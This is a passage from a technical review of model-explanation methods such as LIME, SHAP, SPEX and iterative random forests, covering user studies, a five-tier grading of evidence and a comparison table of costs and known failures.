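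*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result: scores for single features can't represent even very simple functions in which one group of features acts together, as in the film review. Scores for groups can represent these functions, but a user who wants to know the effect of a particular change still has to test it.

### Studies with people

User studies can measure whether people like an explanation, can predict the model's output from it, or make better decisions with it. The first two are easier to measure and favour short explanations that match what people already believe.

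Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it was an option, but chose gradient times input only 7 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

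Judging explanations by intuition is risky because a model may be wrong in a way nobody expects. If a diagnostic network relies on an image artefact, the accurate explanation will look strange, and a doctor may prefer a false one. Krishna and colleagues also cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

None of this shows that LIME or SHAP improves decisions. The user studies of GLIME and Anchors didn't measure decisions, and the experiment with SHAP that Kumar and colleagues cite found no evidence of a benefit. A convincing trial would give one group only the model's prediction and another group the prediction with an explanation. It would include cases where the model is wrong and count the correct decisions in each group. Without the first group, we couldn't separate the explanation's benefit from the prediction's.

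### Levels of evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose grading methods on five tiers, with stronger evidence required at each:

1. The model predicts well, the explanation describes it accurately, and the result is useful for a stated task.
2. Independent experts can check the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls.
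3. The explanations are stable under small changes and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works on dozens of datasets and recovers known answers in controlled tests.
5. The explanations lead to new predictions that later experiments confirm.

SPEX is graded as partly meeting tiers 1, 2 and 4 and as not addressing tiers 3 and 5. Its interactions predict outputs better than linear scores do, but they are hard to read. The sentences that people marked in HotpotQA are also a weak check, because they don't show which sentences must act together. The lowest grade for tier 5 seems slightly harsh, because an intervention did confirm a prediction, although only on a single puzzle. In the modified trolley problem, deleting a sentence that SPEX had singled out made a model more accurate.

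Iterative random forests, which look for features that repeatedly appear together along the paths of decision trees, get the highest grades. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that the method suggested. Few explanation methods have evidence of this kind, but five is a small sample. Yu also helped develop all four methods that the paper grades, and work on iterative random forests inspired the framework.

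Sanchez and Yu don't grade LIME, SHAP or the signal methods, but by their criteria LIME and SHAP would probably lose marks on tier 3, because their scores can change with the kernel width, the baseline or the random masks. They would also lose marks on tier 4, because they assign importance to suppressors in data with known answers. PatternLocal has done better on such data, but only on a few benchmarks. None of the tests of these methods described so far reaches tier 5.

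### The families side by side

The table includes gradient and relevance methods for comparison. Costs are for one explanation, and d is the number of features.

| Family | Question answered | Access needed | Model evaluations | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and relevance scores | How sensitive is the output to each feature, or how much does each contribute? | The network's derivatives or layers | 1 forward and 1 backward pass; 25 to several hundred for Integrated Gradients | LRP placed 85 percent of its score on the right object in CLEVR-XAI | Credit for suppressors; some rules give nearly the same map for every class |
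| Signal methods | Which part of the input varies with what the model detected? | Training data, plus weights or outputs | 1 forward and 1 backward pass once the patterns are known; as many as LIME for PatternLocal | Patterns closely matched the true signal in simulated brain data | PatternAttribution barely depends on the last layers; PatternLocal needs aligned data |
| Random perturbation | How does the output change when parts of the input are removed or altered? | Outputs only, except for SmoothGrad | d + 1 for occlusion; 32 or more for ContextCite; 1,000 to 8,000 for LIME and RISE on images | ContextCite ranked hidden instructions first in over 95 percent of tests | Opposite effects cancel; LIME's scores depend on the kernel width |
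| Shapley values | What is a feature's average effect over all orders of adding features? | Outputs, plus data for marginal or conditional averages | 2^d for exact values; often hundreds to thousands for estimates | Proof that the scores are unique once v is fixed; accurate estimates on many datasets | Different baselines give different scores; the sign may not show what a change would do |
| Interaction methods | Which features act together, and how strongly? | Outputs only for SPEX and ProxySPEX; weights or derivatives for some others | For 100 features, about 1,300 to 5,300 for ProxySPEX and 31,000 for SPEX | Better predictions on new masks than linear surrogates | Searches can miss large or isolated interactions; long lists are hard to read |
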